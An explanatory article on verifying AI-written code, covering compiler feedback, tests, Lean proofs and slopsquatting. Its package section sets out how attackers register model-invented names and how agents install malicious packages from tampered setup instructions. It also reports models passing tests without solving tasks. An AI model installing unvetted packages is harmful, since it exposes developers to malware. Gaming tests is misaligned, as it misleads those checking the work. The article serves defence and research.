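On average, the share of programs that failed to compile fell from 20.7% to 13.1%, and the share that passed their tests rose from 59.5% to 63.0%. Much of the rise in passing programs came from two results, Kimi K2.7 Code on translation and GLM 5.2 on changed functions. Claude Opus 4.8 already did well with ordinary feedback, and its pass rate rose by less than two percentage points on each task. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, often repeated the same faulty beginning after a restart.

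Early checks also added less time, an average of 135 seconds per program instead of 233. When something was wrong, the models stopped sooner, on average a third of the way through a file. The reports were shorter too, averaging 5.5 diagnostics instead of 13.8.

The gains would probably be smaller in everyday work. The researchers started with 100 C libraries and left out about 80 that GPT 5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 could translate without feedback. Their software also required the model to write whole files before the ordinary compiler ran, whereas a coding agent can write one function, compile it and continue. In the replayed files, a simpler version that checked only finished functions had a median delay of 14 lines, so compiling more often would bring much of the benefit.

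### What developers use in 2026

The three methods make different demands on developers and on the model.

| | Compile the finished program | Constrained decoding | Generative compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's text | The probabilities of the next token | The model's text as it arrives |
| What developers have to build | Only the loop around the compiler | A prefix checker that reproduces the language's rules | A sealor, about 5,000 lines for Rust |
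| Explanation for the model | A diagnostic, often long | None | A diagnostic, usually shorter |
| Can the model change earlier lines? | Yes | No | Yes, by starting again |
| Distorts the choice of tokens | No | Yes | No |

Coding agents usually compile after generation, which works with any model and any language that has a compiler.

Constrained decoding is also in use, mainly with grammars and for structured data. Özgü and colleagues report that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running open models on servers, include grammar tools. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't reveal the full next-token probabilities, so customers can't add their own prefix checker. The companies can build one in, and Mündler and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so for JSON, a common data format, to make a model's output fit a schema that lists the permitted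 fields.

JSON suits the method because its grammar is small enough for a checker to cover completely. If the shop's developers also supply a schema that lists every setting and forbids all others, the model can't write the invented `max_refund`, though it could still set the real `refund_limit` to the wrong amount. A list of real packages could block invented package names in the same way.

For general programming languages, constrained decoding with types still appears to be confined to research. The systems cover only parts of a language, and Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found none for Rust to compare with their own. Generative compilation is also a research prototype, but the makers of coding agents could add it themselves, without help from the company that runs the model. The researchers suggest giving it to the agent as a tool and letting the agent decide when to check its unfinished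 code.

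## What do tests and machine-checked proofs add?

A compiler has no information about what a program's answer should be. A test supplies the right answer for a few chosen inputs. A formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, can cover every input, and a proof checker can then verify that the program meets it.

### What a passing test establishes

Suppose the shop wants to know its largest order total, and a model writes:

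```typescript
function largestTotal(totals: number[]): number {
  const sorted = [...totals].sort();
  return sorted[sorted.length - 1];
}
```

The function copies the list, sorts the copy and returns the last item. Everything it uses exists and the types fit, so the compiler accepts it. It also passes the first three of these tests:

| Input | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| `[5, 3, 7]` | 7 | 7 |
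| `[20, 35, 10]` | 35 | 35 |
| `[8]` | 8 | 8 |
| `[9, 40]` | 40 | 9 |

JavaScript's `sort` compares items as text unless the programmer supplies a comparison function, so it puts 9 after 40. The first three tests couldn't reveal this because the totals in each list have the same number of digits. Passing them establishes only that the function returns the expected output for those three inputs. Each test runs every line of the function, so a coverage report, which measures how much of the code the tests run, would show 100%.

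Tests catch invented methods more easily than ordinary bugs. A call to an invented method fails in any test that runs it, but an ordinary bug, such as a sorting error, shows up only if someone picks an input that triggers it and knows the correct output.

### Trying more inputs

In property-based testing, the programmer writes a condition that every result must satisfy, and a tool generates inputs to test it. For `largestTotal`, the result must be in the list, and no total in the list may be larger. When the input is `[9, 40]`, the function's result fails the second part of this condition.

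If a fraction p of the generated inputs trigger a bug, the chance that n random inputs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The sorting bug in `largestTotal` causes wrong answers for 720 of the 9,801 pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 99, or 7.3%. A hundred random pairs would all miss it only about once in 2,000 attempts. But a hundred random inputs would almost certainly miss a bug that affects one input in a million, and a tool that generated only two-digit totals would never find the sorting bug.

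Programmers can also compare the new program with an existing one they trust. JavaScript's built-in `Math.max` already finds the largest of several numbers, so a tool could run both functions on thousands of lists and report any difference. This works best when a model is translating or rewriting code, since the original program supplies the expected results. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared Rust programs with translations into Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. They ran 105 of the translations on 19,555 test cases, and every result matched. A comparison like this can't detect mistakes already in the original program.

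### How much test-passing code is usable?

In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with a manual review of code written by an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis. Human developers had already solved these issues, taking 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests that the agent couldn't see.

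The agent passed all of an issue's tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without changes.

Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing problems. One didn't correctly implement the core of the task, despite passing every test. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took.

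The sample was very small, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. In a follow-up by METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes to address issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects.

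Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

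Some of the rejected changes only had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because the models had one attempt and no feedback. Human developers usually revise a change after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality, so current models may well do better.

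Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, published the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026, which grades this directly. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers helped build it, and a maintainer of the relevant project wrote each task's scoring guide.

### Wrong solutions that pass the tests

Developers usually write tests to confirm that their own change works. The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from such changes, so they may not reliably reject other people's wrong solutions.

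*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened these tests and applied them to 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents. GPT-5 first wrote tests for lines of code that the existing ones didn't run. It then wrote deliberately wrong solutions that still passed, and added tests to reject them.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the solutions, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

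One task involved Django, a framework for building websites in Python. The program had to send a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only contain text. The original test used the password `secret`, which is already text, so twenty-five solutions passed the test without converting the password to text. These solutions would fail if someone's password were stored as a number.

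GPT-5's first set of tests exposed wrong solutions to 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for the lines of code the first set hadn't run raised this only to 198, while the tests designed to catch deliberately wrong solutions raised it to 251.

Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected solutions by hand. They found that 47 had faulty logic, 35 handled the main case but missed other cases, and 7 had type mismatches, the sort of error a type checker might find.

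The 19.8% may be too high, because strengthened tests can also reject correct solutions. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which a new test required something peculiar to the reference solution, such as behaviour not requested in the issue. They corrected those tests before counting. Excluding the 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected solutions, about 15% of the total. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that 53 is the number of tasks with faulty tests, not the number of correct solutions wrongly rejected. It also cites an OpenAI audit that found similar faults in the benchmark's original tests, including requirements missing from the issue description.

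Earlier studies found fewer wrong solutions. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 12.75% of a GPT-4 agent's solutions passed the tests but were wrong, and another in which the average for three systems was 7.8%. The studies covered different agents and looked for errors in different ways, so the rising figures don't show that agents have got worse.

### When the model writes its own tests

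Coding agents often write the tests as well as the code. These tests catch many slips but are poor at catching misunderstandings, because the model can make the same wrong assumption in both.

The shop's `amountDue` function bills a customer for the last order in the list, which is correct only if the newest order comes last. If the database returns the newest order first, the function will bill customers for their oldest order. A model that made this mistake in the function will probably also write a test in which the newest order comes last, and the test will pass.

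Suppose a model misunderstands 10 out of 100 requests. If a person writes the tests and independently misunderstands 10 of the 100, both will be wrong about the same request only once on average. Even then, the program passes only if both misunderstood the request in the same way. If the model writes both the code and the tests from a single reading of each request, all 10 wrong programs could pass.

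A model can also copy a mistake into a test. If it runs `largestTotal([9, 40])`, wrongly gets 9 and records that as the expected result, the test will fail once someone fixes the function.

A model can write flawed tests even when it has a correct solution to work from. GPT-5 had the reference solution when it wrote tests for Yu and colleagues, but for about one task in ten its tests were too specific to that solution.

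A common way to grade a test written by a model is to check that it fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference solution. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) also runs the tests on several other solutions to the same issue, some correct and some incorrect. A good test should accept every correct solution, however it is implemented, and reject every incorrect one.

Models sometimes satisfy a test without solving the task. Such shortcuts, like misunderstandings of the task, are easier to detect when someone other than the model chooses some of the expected results and the model can't see or change them, as in METR's first study.

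### How Lean checks a proof

A specification for `largestTotal` could require that, for every list with at least one total,

result ∈ totals, and t ≤ result for every t in totals.

These are the same two conditions as in the property-based test, but a proof has to establish them for every possible list. Nobody can prove them for the version that uses `sort`, because `[9, 40]` is a counterexample.

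Lean treats each mathematical statement as a type, and a proof as a value of that type. Checking a proof is therefore a kind of type checking. This short example proves that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum:

```lean
theorem add_order (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The statement, `a + b = b + a`, comes before the `:=`, and the proof comes after it. The proof is a single reference to `Nat.add_comm`, a lemma (a theorem that helps to prove others) in Lean's library. If a model invents a lemma, such as `Nat.sum_reverse_law`, Lean reports an unknown name, just as the TypeScript compiler rejects `sumBy`.

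Lean also catches the use of something real for the wrong purpose. Ordinary type checkers often miss this mistake, as TypeScript did when it accepted `splice` in place of `slice`. In Lean, a lemma's type is its full statement. `Nat.mul_comm` exists, but Lean rejects it here because it proves that a × b = b × a.

Long proofs rely on software that searches for missing steps, and increasingly on language models. Because both can make mistakes, Lean passes the finished proof to its kernel, a small program that checks every step. Nobody has to trust the software or the model that found the proof.

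An invented lemma can get past Lean's kernel only if the author tells Lean to accept it without proof, either by declaring it as an axiom or by writing `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes without proof, so a reviewer only has to check that the list contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

### Two very long proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer found a serious gap that took Wiles about a year to repair. The final version, published in 1995, was 129 pages long.

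In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody could realistically check that much by reading it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof contains no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

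Anthropic also used a separate program to confirm that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library of mathematics. Without that step, the agents could have proved a slightly different theorem, and the kernel would have accepted the proof.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. Their proof was one seventh as long as the first. The agents received 47 lemmas from the earlier proof and a list of 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem itself. A grader checked each proof submitted to the shared project, so agents could use one another's results without judging whether they were right.

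Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. Groups are mathematical objects that describe symmetry, and the theorem lists all the building blocks of finite groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

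The project also turned up errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints or a missing assumption, but Axiom had to resolve 34 problems that were more significant. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton and colleagues' *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* uses a different argument for this theorem from the published one. Expert readers can miss gaps like these, but Lean doesn't accept a proof with a missing step.

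Lean can have bugs. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found one that affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. People can also check important proofs with a second kernel. Slides from Lean (2026) list three alternatives to the standard kernel, written independently in Rust or in Lean itself.

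### Proving that programs are correct

The same method works for software, and language models became much better at it during 2026. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark published in May, contains programming-competition problems in Rust. Its tasks include writing a program, writing its specification, and proving that the program meets the specification. Each model had one attempt.

| Task | GPT-5.5's success rate |
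|---|---|
| Write the program | 97.5% |
| Write the specification | 57.2% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 13.8% |
| All three, from a description in English | 6.8% |

By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had proofs for all 1,007 problems. They translated each program and its specification into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and agents using Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The agents could not change a program or its specification, and the final check rejected any proof that used `sorry` or an extra axiom.

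One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. In each pass through a loop, the program removes the number's last digit and appends it to the result. Starting from 123, it has 12 left and a result of 3 after the first pass, then 1 and 32, then nothing and 321. To prove that this works for every number, an agent has to find a loop invariant, a condition that stays true after every pass. Claude Opus 5.5 used the condition that reversing the remaining digits and appending them to the result so far gives the expected answer. The model wrote the whole proof in about two minutes.

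The October result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 13.8%, because Claude Opus 5.5 is a newer model and its agents could read Lean's error messages and submit a proof for checking up to 40 times. Serbanuta and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts help on the benchmark's original proof task, which uses a Rust verifier called Verus. Of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, proved all 50 of the Lean theorems that had taken Opus the longest, even at its lowest effort setting.

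Researchers have also used agents to verify practical software. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes lean-zip, a file-compression library that Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, wrote with Claude Code in about two months. Its main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than 1 GiB returns exactly the original, which no set of tests could establish.

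### Nobody can prove that the specification is right

A proof checker compares a program with its specification, so it accepts a useless program if the specification is too weak. Several plausible specifications for `largestTotal` have this problem:

| Specification | A wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Always return 0 |
| The result is at least as large as every total | Add up all the totals, if none is negative |
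| The result is one of the totals | Return the first total |
| The result is one of the totals, and at least as large as every total | None, if the list has at least one total |

The first row comes from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much "verified" programs prove. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using a method from an earlier paper. On a set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement about what the result should be, and only 1.9% referred to a condition defined in the specification.

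Most of these programs probably worked, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the basic tests. The model may have left out conditions on the result because the example in the prompt had none. But for most of them, "verified" meant little more than that the program was well formed and would eventually finish.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system in which every verified part of a program had to refer to a condition in the specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could mistakes in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

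Specifications often leave out requirements that seem too obvious to write down. In *AxDafny* (2026), agents produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. When compiled to Python, only 6 of these programs passed the competition's tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory, but none failed because of a wrong answer.

The lean-zip theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, as long as the decompressor did the same. Ordinary tests can rule this out by checking that the library makes files smaller and can read files made by other programs.

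Some bugs are also outside what the theorem covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports two bugs found by running a verified version of the zlib compression library on a huge number of generated inputs. One was in a part of the program that had no specification, and it could make the program stop responding. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs. The proofs assume that the runtime is correct.

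Tools can also test specifications, by checking that they accept correct results and reject incorrect ones. Vempaty and colleagues had 1,316 verified Rust programs that had passed their tests, but only 535 (41%) also passed the checks on their specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues could test 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications in this way. An agent reviewed 209 of the other 349 against the originals and found no mistakes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code in Lean, reports a similar gap. Agents certified solutions to 158 of 161 problems, but only 65 were accepted in the end-to-end evaluation.

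These checks still depend on somebody knowing the right answers. The shop's owner asked for the largest order total without mentioning cancelled orders. A formal specification has to include them or leave them out, and Lean can't determine which the owner wanted. If a model writes both the specification and the program, it can make the same wrong assumption in both and still prove that the program meets the specification.

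A person therefore has to read the specification, though not necessarily the proof. This is manageable for Fermat's Last Theorem, since the statement fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means. Serbanuta and colleagues also started from specifications that experts had reviewed. They don't yet know how well their results will carry over to their customers' software, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

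## Why can an invented package name pass the check?

An invented package name can pass the check if a stranger has published a package under that name. The installer looks the name up in a registry such as PyPI or npm, where anyone with an email address can publish a new package without review. A stranger can't make the method `orders.sumBy` exist this way, because only the shop's own code and its libraries can define it.

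### From a missing package to a malicious one

Suppose the shop wants to send invoices as PDF files, and a model tells the developer to install a package that nobody has published. The command fails with a "not found" error, and the developer loses a minute. In *npx Confusion*, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, which sells protection against malicious packages, describes getting such an error when he followed a project's documentation. He writes that if someone had registered the name, npm's tool would only have asked whether it was OK to proceed, and he would have pressed "y".

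Registering a package under a name that language models tend to invent, so that people install it, is known as slopsquatting. The older trick of typosquatting relies on names that people mistype. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, by the independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov, sets out how an attack would work:

1. The attacker puts many coding questions to one or more models and collects the package names they invent.
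2. The attacker registers malicious packages under those names.
3. A developer asks a similar question, and the model suggests one of the names.
4. The developer's package manager finds the name in the registry, then downloads and installs the package.

Registration is free, and Churilov's survey of five models cost about $1,160. The attack can succeed even if the developer never runs the finished program. As *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) points out, `pip install` can run a package's code during installation. A malicious package can then steal passwords and access keys from the developer's computer. An invented package name can therefore be harder to catch than an invented method, and much more harmful.

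A model's response to an error message can make things worse. In *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park describes asking OpenAI's Deep Research for a small web application. The code failed when he ran it, and ChatGPT suggested fixing the error by installing a missing package, which didn't exist. If an attacker had published malware under that name, the attempted fix would have installed it.

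Attackers can't register every invented name. In Churilov's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the npm package `@opentelemetry/auto`, but whoever owns the `@opentelemetry` prefix, which npm calls a scope, controls every name under it. Bar Lanyado, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, found similar obstacles in .NET and Go. Microsoft's .NET registry reserves some prefixes for large companies. Go has no central registry, and many of the Go packages that models invented pointed to web domains or GitHub accounts that already had owners.

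### Do models repeat their inventions?

A name that a model invents only once is of little use to an attacker. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) summarises the first large study of invented package names, which the team presented at the USENIX Security conference that year. They generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

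When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented package names, about 45% of the names reappeared in all ten attempts and about 60% in at least one. An attacker could therefore find many of the names by asking a model ordinary questions. However, only 19% of the names came from more than one model.

The invented names also follow patterns. According to Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, 38% of the names in that study combined parts of real ones. Others came from the wrong language, and 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

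### Five models in 2026

In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models. About half the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a language model had written the rest. Each model answered each prompt once, without web search, producing 199,840 answers in total. Churilov extracted the package names from install commands and import statements.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions |
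|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 2.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per answer, because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, so it might do better with more. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, did about as well as the commercial ones. Every model invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result.

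The five rates fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, the best result of 2024, and that year's average for commercial models. The comparison is rough, because Spracklen and colleagues also asked models directly which packages their code needed.

The five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These names are the most valuable to an attacker because registering one could reach users of all five models. Slightly more than half are one character away from the name of a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of the others from tutorials that call a package by an informal name. The models may also extend naming conventions too far. Four of the names refer to parts of Ember, a JavaScript framework, that programs can import but developers can't install separately.

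Nobody knows how many of the 104 names an attacker could register. The security company Socket judged that 12 of the 16 JavaScript names were available. PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier version of the Python list but has not yet said which names it would allow.

### What the corrected figures changed

Older articles give Churilov's range as 4.62% to 6.10% and the number of shared names as 127. He replaced both figures in November 2026 after checking every name against the live registries.

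The earlier versions relied on lists of packages from 2025, so they counted a package published between then and the tests as invented. They also did not properly distinguish a package's name from the name used to import it. For example, Python code imports the package `scikit-learn` as `sklearn`, and the earlier versions could count this correct import as an invented package.

Churilov's corrections reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 referred to packages that had existed at the time, 44 were names that no registry would accept, and 12 were unclear cases or variant spellings. Rates fell by about a fifth for every model.

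The figure of 127 shared names was a miscount; the stored data contained 139. Of the 35 names Churilov dropped, 26 came only from correct import statements. He also withdrew an estimate that attackers could register 53 of the shared names. The main patterns still held, including the higher rates for Python and the low rate for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Other studies have made the related mistake of counting modules that come with Python, such as `math`, as invented packages. These modules don't appear in PyPI because nobody needs to install them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that this mistake raised the measured hallucination rate of eight small models in Python from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov also checked for it and found that it had not affected his results.

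### Have people registered invented names?

Churilov's models invented 2,282 different package names. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of them. One of these packages contained malware, and npm has removed it. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the code of the other 22, so they could be attacks, attempts to protect the names, or ordinary packages whose developers happened to choose the same name.

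On April 30, 2026, a day after privately warning PyPI and Socket, he accidentally published the full list of shared names, which stayed online until November. One of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% in each group. The comparison was too small to detect anything less than roughly a tenfold increase, so it doesn't establish that publishing such lists is safe.

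At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries later removed. So a model can keep recommending a malicious package after its removal. Most or all of these attacks predate the tests, and they may have been ordinary typosquatting, so they don't show that attackers picked the names because models invent them.

The best-documented registrations are harmless ones by researchers. Lanyado noticed that models often gave the wrong name for the command-line tool of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Willison, Lanyado published an empty package under that name in January 2024. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Lanyado had also uploaded a package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners. Some of the remaining downloads did not come directly from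 a model's advice, because people had copied the wrong command into documentation, including an Alibaba research project's.

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) traces the invented package name `react-codeshift`, a blend of the real packages `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The name dates to October 2025, when someone added 47 model-written skills, which are files of instructions for coding agents, to a public repository. Other people copied the repository, and one translated the file into Japanese. When Eriksen registered the name on January 14, 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories.

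His package had about 74 downloads on the first day, a normal number from mirrors and scanners, and then between one and four a day. Downloads of an unused package normally stop after the first day, so he attributes the later ones to agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but download counts don't show who or what installed a package, and he reports only five days of counts.

Once an invented name is in an instruction file, a model is unlikely to question it. Dasu and colleagues found that models caught 86% of misspelled package names in users' requests, but made up code for 94% of plausibly spelled fictional names. When a user asked for one nonexistent package, DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3 attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gives the user less reason to check it.

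There is less evidence of malicious slopsquatting. Durnas, who also works for Aikido, describes an npm package called `unused-imports`, whose name resembles that of a real tool, `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. It contained malware, and npm has since blocked it. In early February 2026 it still had 233 downloads a week. Durnas thinks it may have been slopsquatting but acknowledges nobody can prove what the attacker intended. A person could also have shortened the real name without help from a model.

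### What a lookup in the registry misses

The most obvious defence is to look up each package name before installing it. This catches unregistered names, but the install command would fail harmlessly on those anyway. If an attacker has registered the name, the lookup succeeds and may falsely reassure the developer. Several other defences have the same weakness.

| Defence | Name that nobody has registered | Name that an attacker has registered |
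|---|---|---|
| Look the name up in the registry | Catches it | Accepts it |
| Block unregistered names during generation | Prevents it | Allows it |
| Check the package's age, publisher and history | Catches it | May catch it |
| Install only from a list that people have reviewed | Catches it | Catches it, unless a reviewer was fooled |
| Use a lock file | Installation fails anyway | Doesn't prevent the first installation |

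Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a tool that first checks whether a package name exists on PyPI, then uses a statistical classifier to estimate whether the package is genuine. They tested it on Python code that two Llama models wrote in response to 300 prompts, about a third of them designed to provoke invented package names. The tool flagged 179 suggested packages as invented. Half of them were already on PyPI, so a lookup alone would have accepted them.

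The classifier flagged packages with few signs of active maintenance. Many harmless projects fit that description, so the result doesn't mean that half the packages were malicious. One flagged package, `taskgraph`, belongs to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The result shows that a package's existence doesn't establish that it is trustworthy, but it doesn't measure how often models recommend malware.

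### Keeping models from inventing names

Preventing invented names is still useful, because a model that never suggests an unregistered name gives attackers no new names to register. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with constrained decoding. When it detects `pip install` in a block of code, it allows only the 706,618 package names in a copy of the PyPI index until the command ends. It does not constrain the rest of the answer.

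Without PackMonitor, between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages that five small models recommended did not exist. With it, the rate was zero for all five, but answers took 7% to 28% longer. Asking a model to check its own answer left rates of 2.0% to 7.6%. Training on examples without invented packages cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 16.1% to 2.7% on another set of tasks, but its score on the HumanEval coding benchmark fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

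The zero result applies only to install commands in chat answers. PackMonitor doesn't yet cover files that list a project's packages, or agents that install packages themselves. It also forces the model to output a registered name, even if no package does what the user wants. If an attacker has registered an invented name, a copy of the full index will include it. Developers could avoid this by supplying a shorter list of packages they trust.

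Retrieval is less reliable. Djire and colleagues gave eight small models the names of five relevant packages from the registry along with each request. The table shows the average share of recommended packages that did not exist.

| Language | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% |

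Retrieval made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. The researchers suspect a problem with their npm index or search settings, so better retrieval might help there too.

Coding agents can look up package names, but don't have to. Park gave several agents the ten tasks, out of 100, on which ordinary models had invented the most packages. The agents invented roughly half as many. Cursor, which he had set up to search the web and read current documentation, did best but still invented a few. He ran these tests by hand in 2025, with models that are now old.

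In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), an agent invented far fewer names when it searched the web first. The paper tested Cursor's command-line agent on code repositories, which an agent has to find by the names of both the owner and the project. The agent chose the correct repository in 93.4% of the 939 cases where it searched, and invented one in 99.1% of the 442 cases where it didn't. When told directly to copy a repository, it searched in at least 94% of runs with Gemini and GPT models, but never with Claude Sonnet. Developers could remove this variation by requiring a search. Churilov's rates come from models without search, so they may overstate how often an agent that always searches would invent a package.

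### Checking packages that exist

To catch a malicious package that is already in the registry, a developer or a tool has to look at more than its name. In Raj and Sahu's classifier, two facts accounted for 82% of the weight: how many maintainers a package listed and whether it linked to a GitHub page. A simple rule based on those two facts did as well as the full classifier, but an attacker can fake both. Spracklen and colleagues warn that attackers can also write convincing documentation and set up a matching GitHub project, which could mislead both a careful person and an agent that searches the web.

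A long history is harder to fake. Durnas advises checking who published a package and when, and distrusting one that appeared last week. A company could automate the age check by refusing any package less than a month old, which would give the registry and security companies time to find malware. An attacker could still wait out the month. Download counts are a poor guide, since Lanyado's package drew many downloads even though it was empty.

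A list of packages that people have reviewed and approved gives stronger protection. If the shop's developers can install only from such a list, the invented PDF package will fail to install even if an attacker has registered it. Many companies do this with an internal registry. Someone has to review each new package, however, and Spracklen and colleagues note that the protection is only as good as that review.

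A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project, often with a hash, a short code calculated from the package's contents. If an attacker later changes a package that the shop already uses, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops. But when a model adds a new package, the lock file records whatever the registry supplies, including malware. Spracklen and colleagues recommend hashes and internal registries but didn't measure how many attacks either would stop.

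Agents make these checks more important, because an agent with permission to install packages may install one before anyone sees its name. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* tested agents on setup instructions that attackers had tampered with. The agents often installed the malicious packages, although the same models could recognise the attacks when asked to look for them. Most attacks failed once the researchers added a short security instruction and a program that checked each package's name, source and version before its code could run.

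## Do coding agents do better in typed languages?

A type checker rejects `orders.sumBy("total")` before the program runs, while Python reports the error only when it runs that line, which may be months later. This suggests that coding agents should do better in typed languages, as GitHub argues on its blog.

In GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages*, Cassidy Williams argues that developers need a safety net for code they didn't write, and that types provide one. Her main statistic is the finding by Mündler and colleagues that 94% of compilation errors were failed type checks, and she jokes about how much better life would be if 94% of your failures went away. But most of the programs that failed their tests in that study had compiled.

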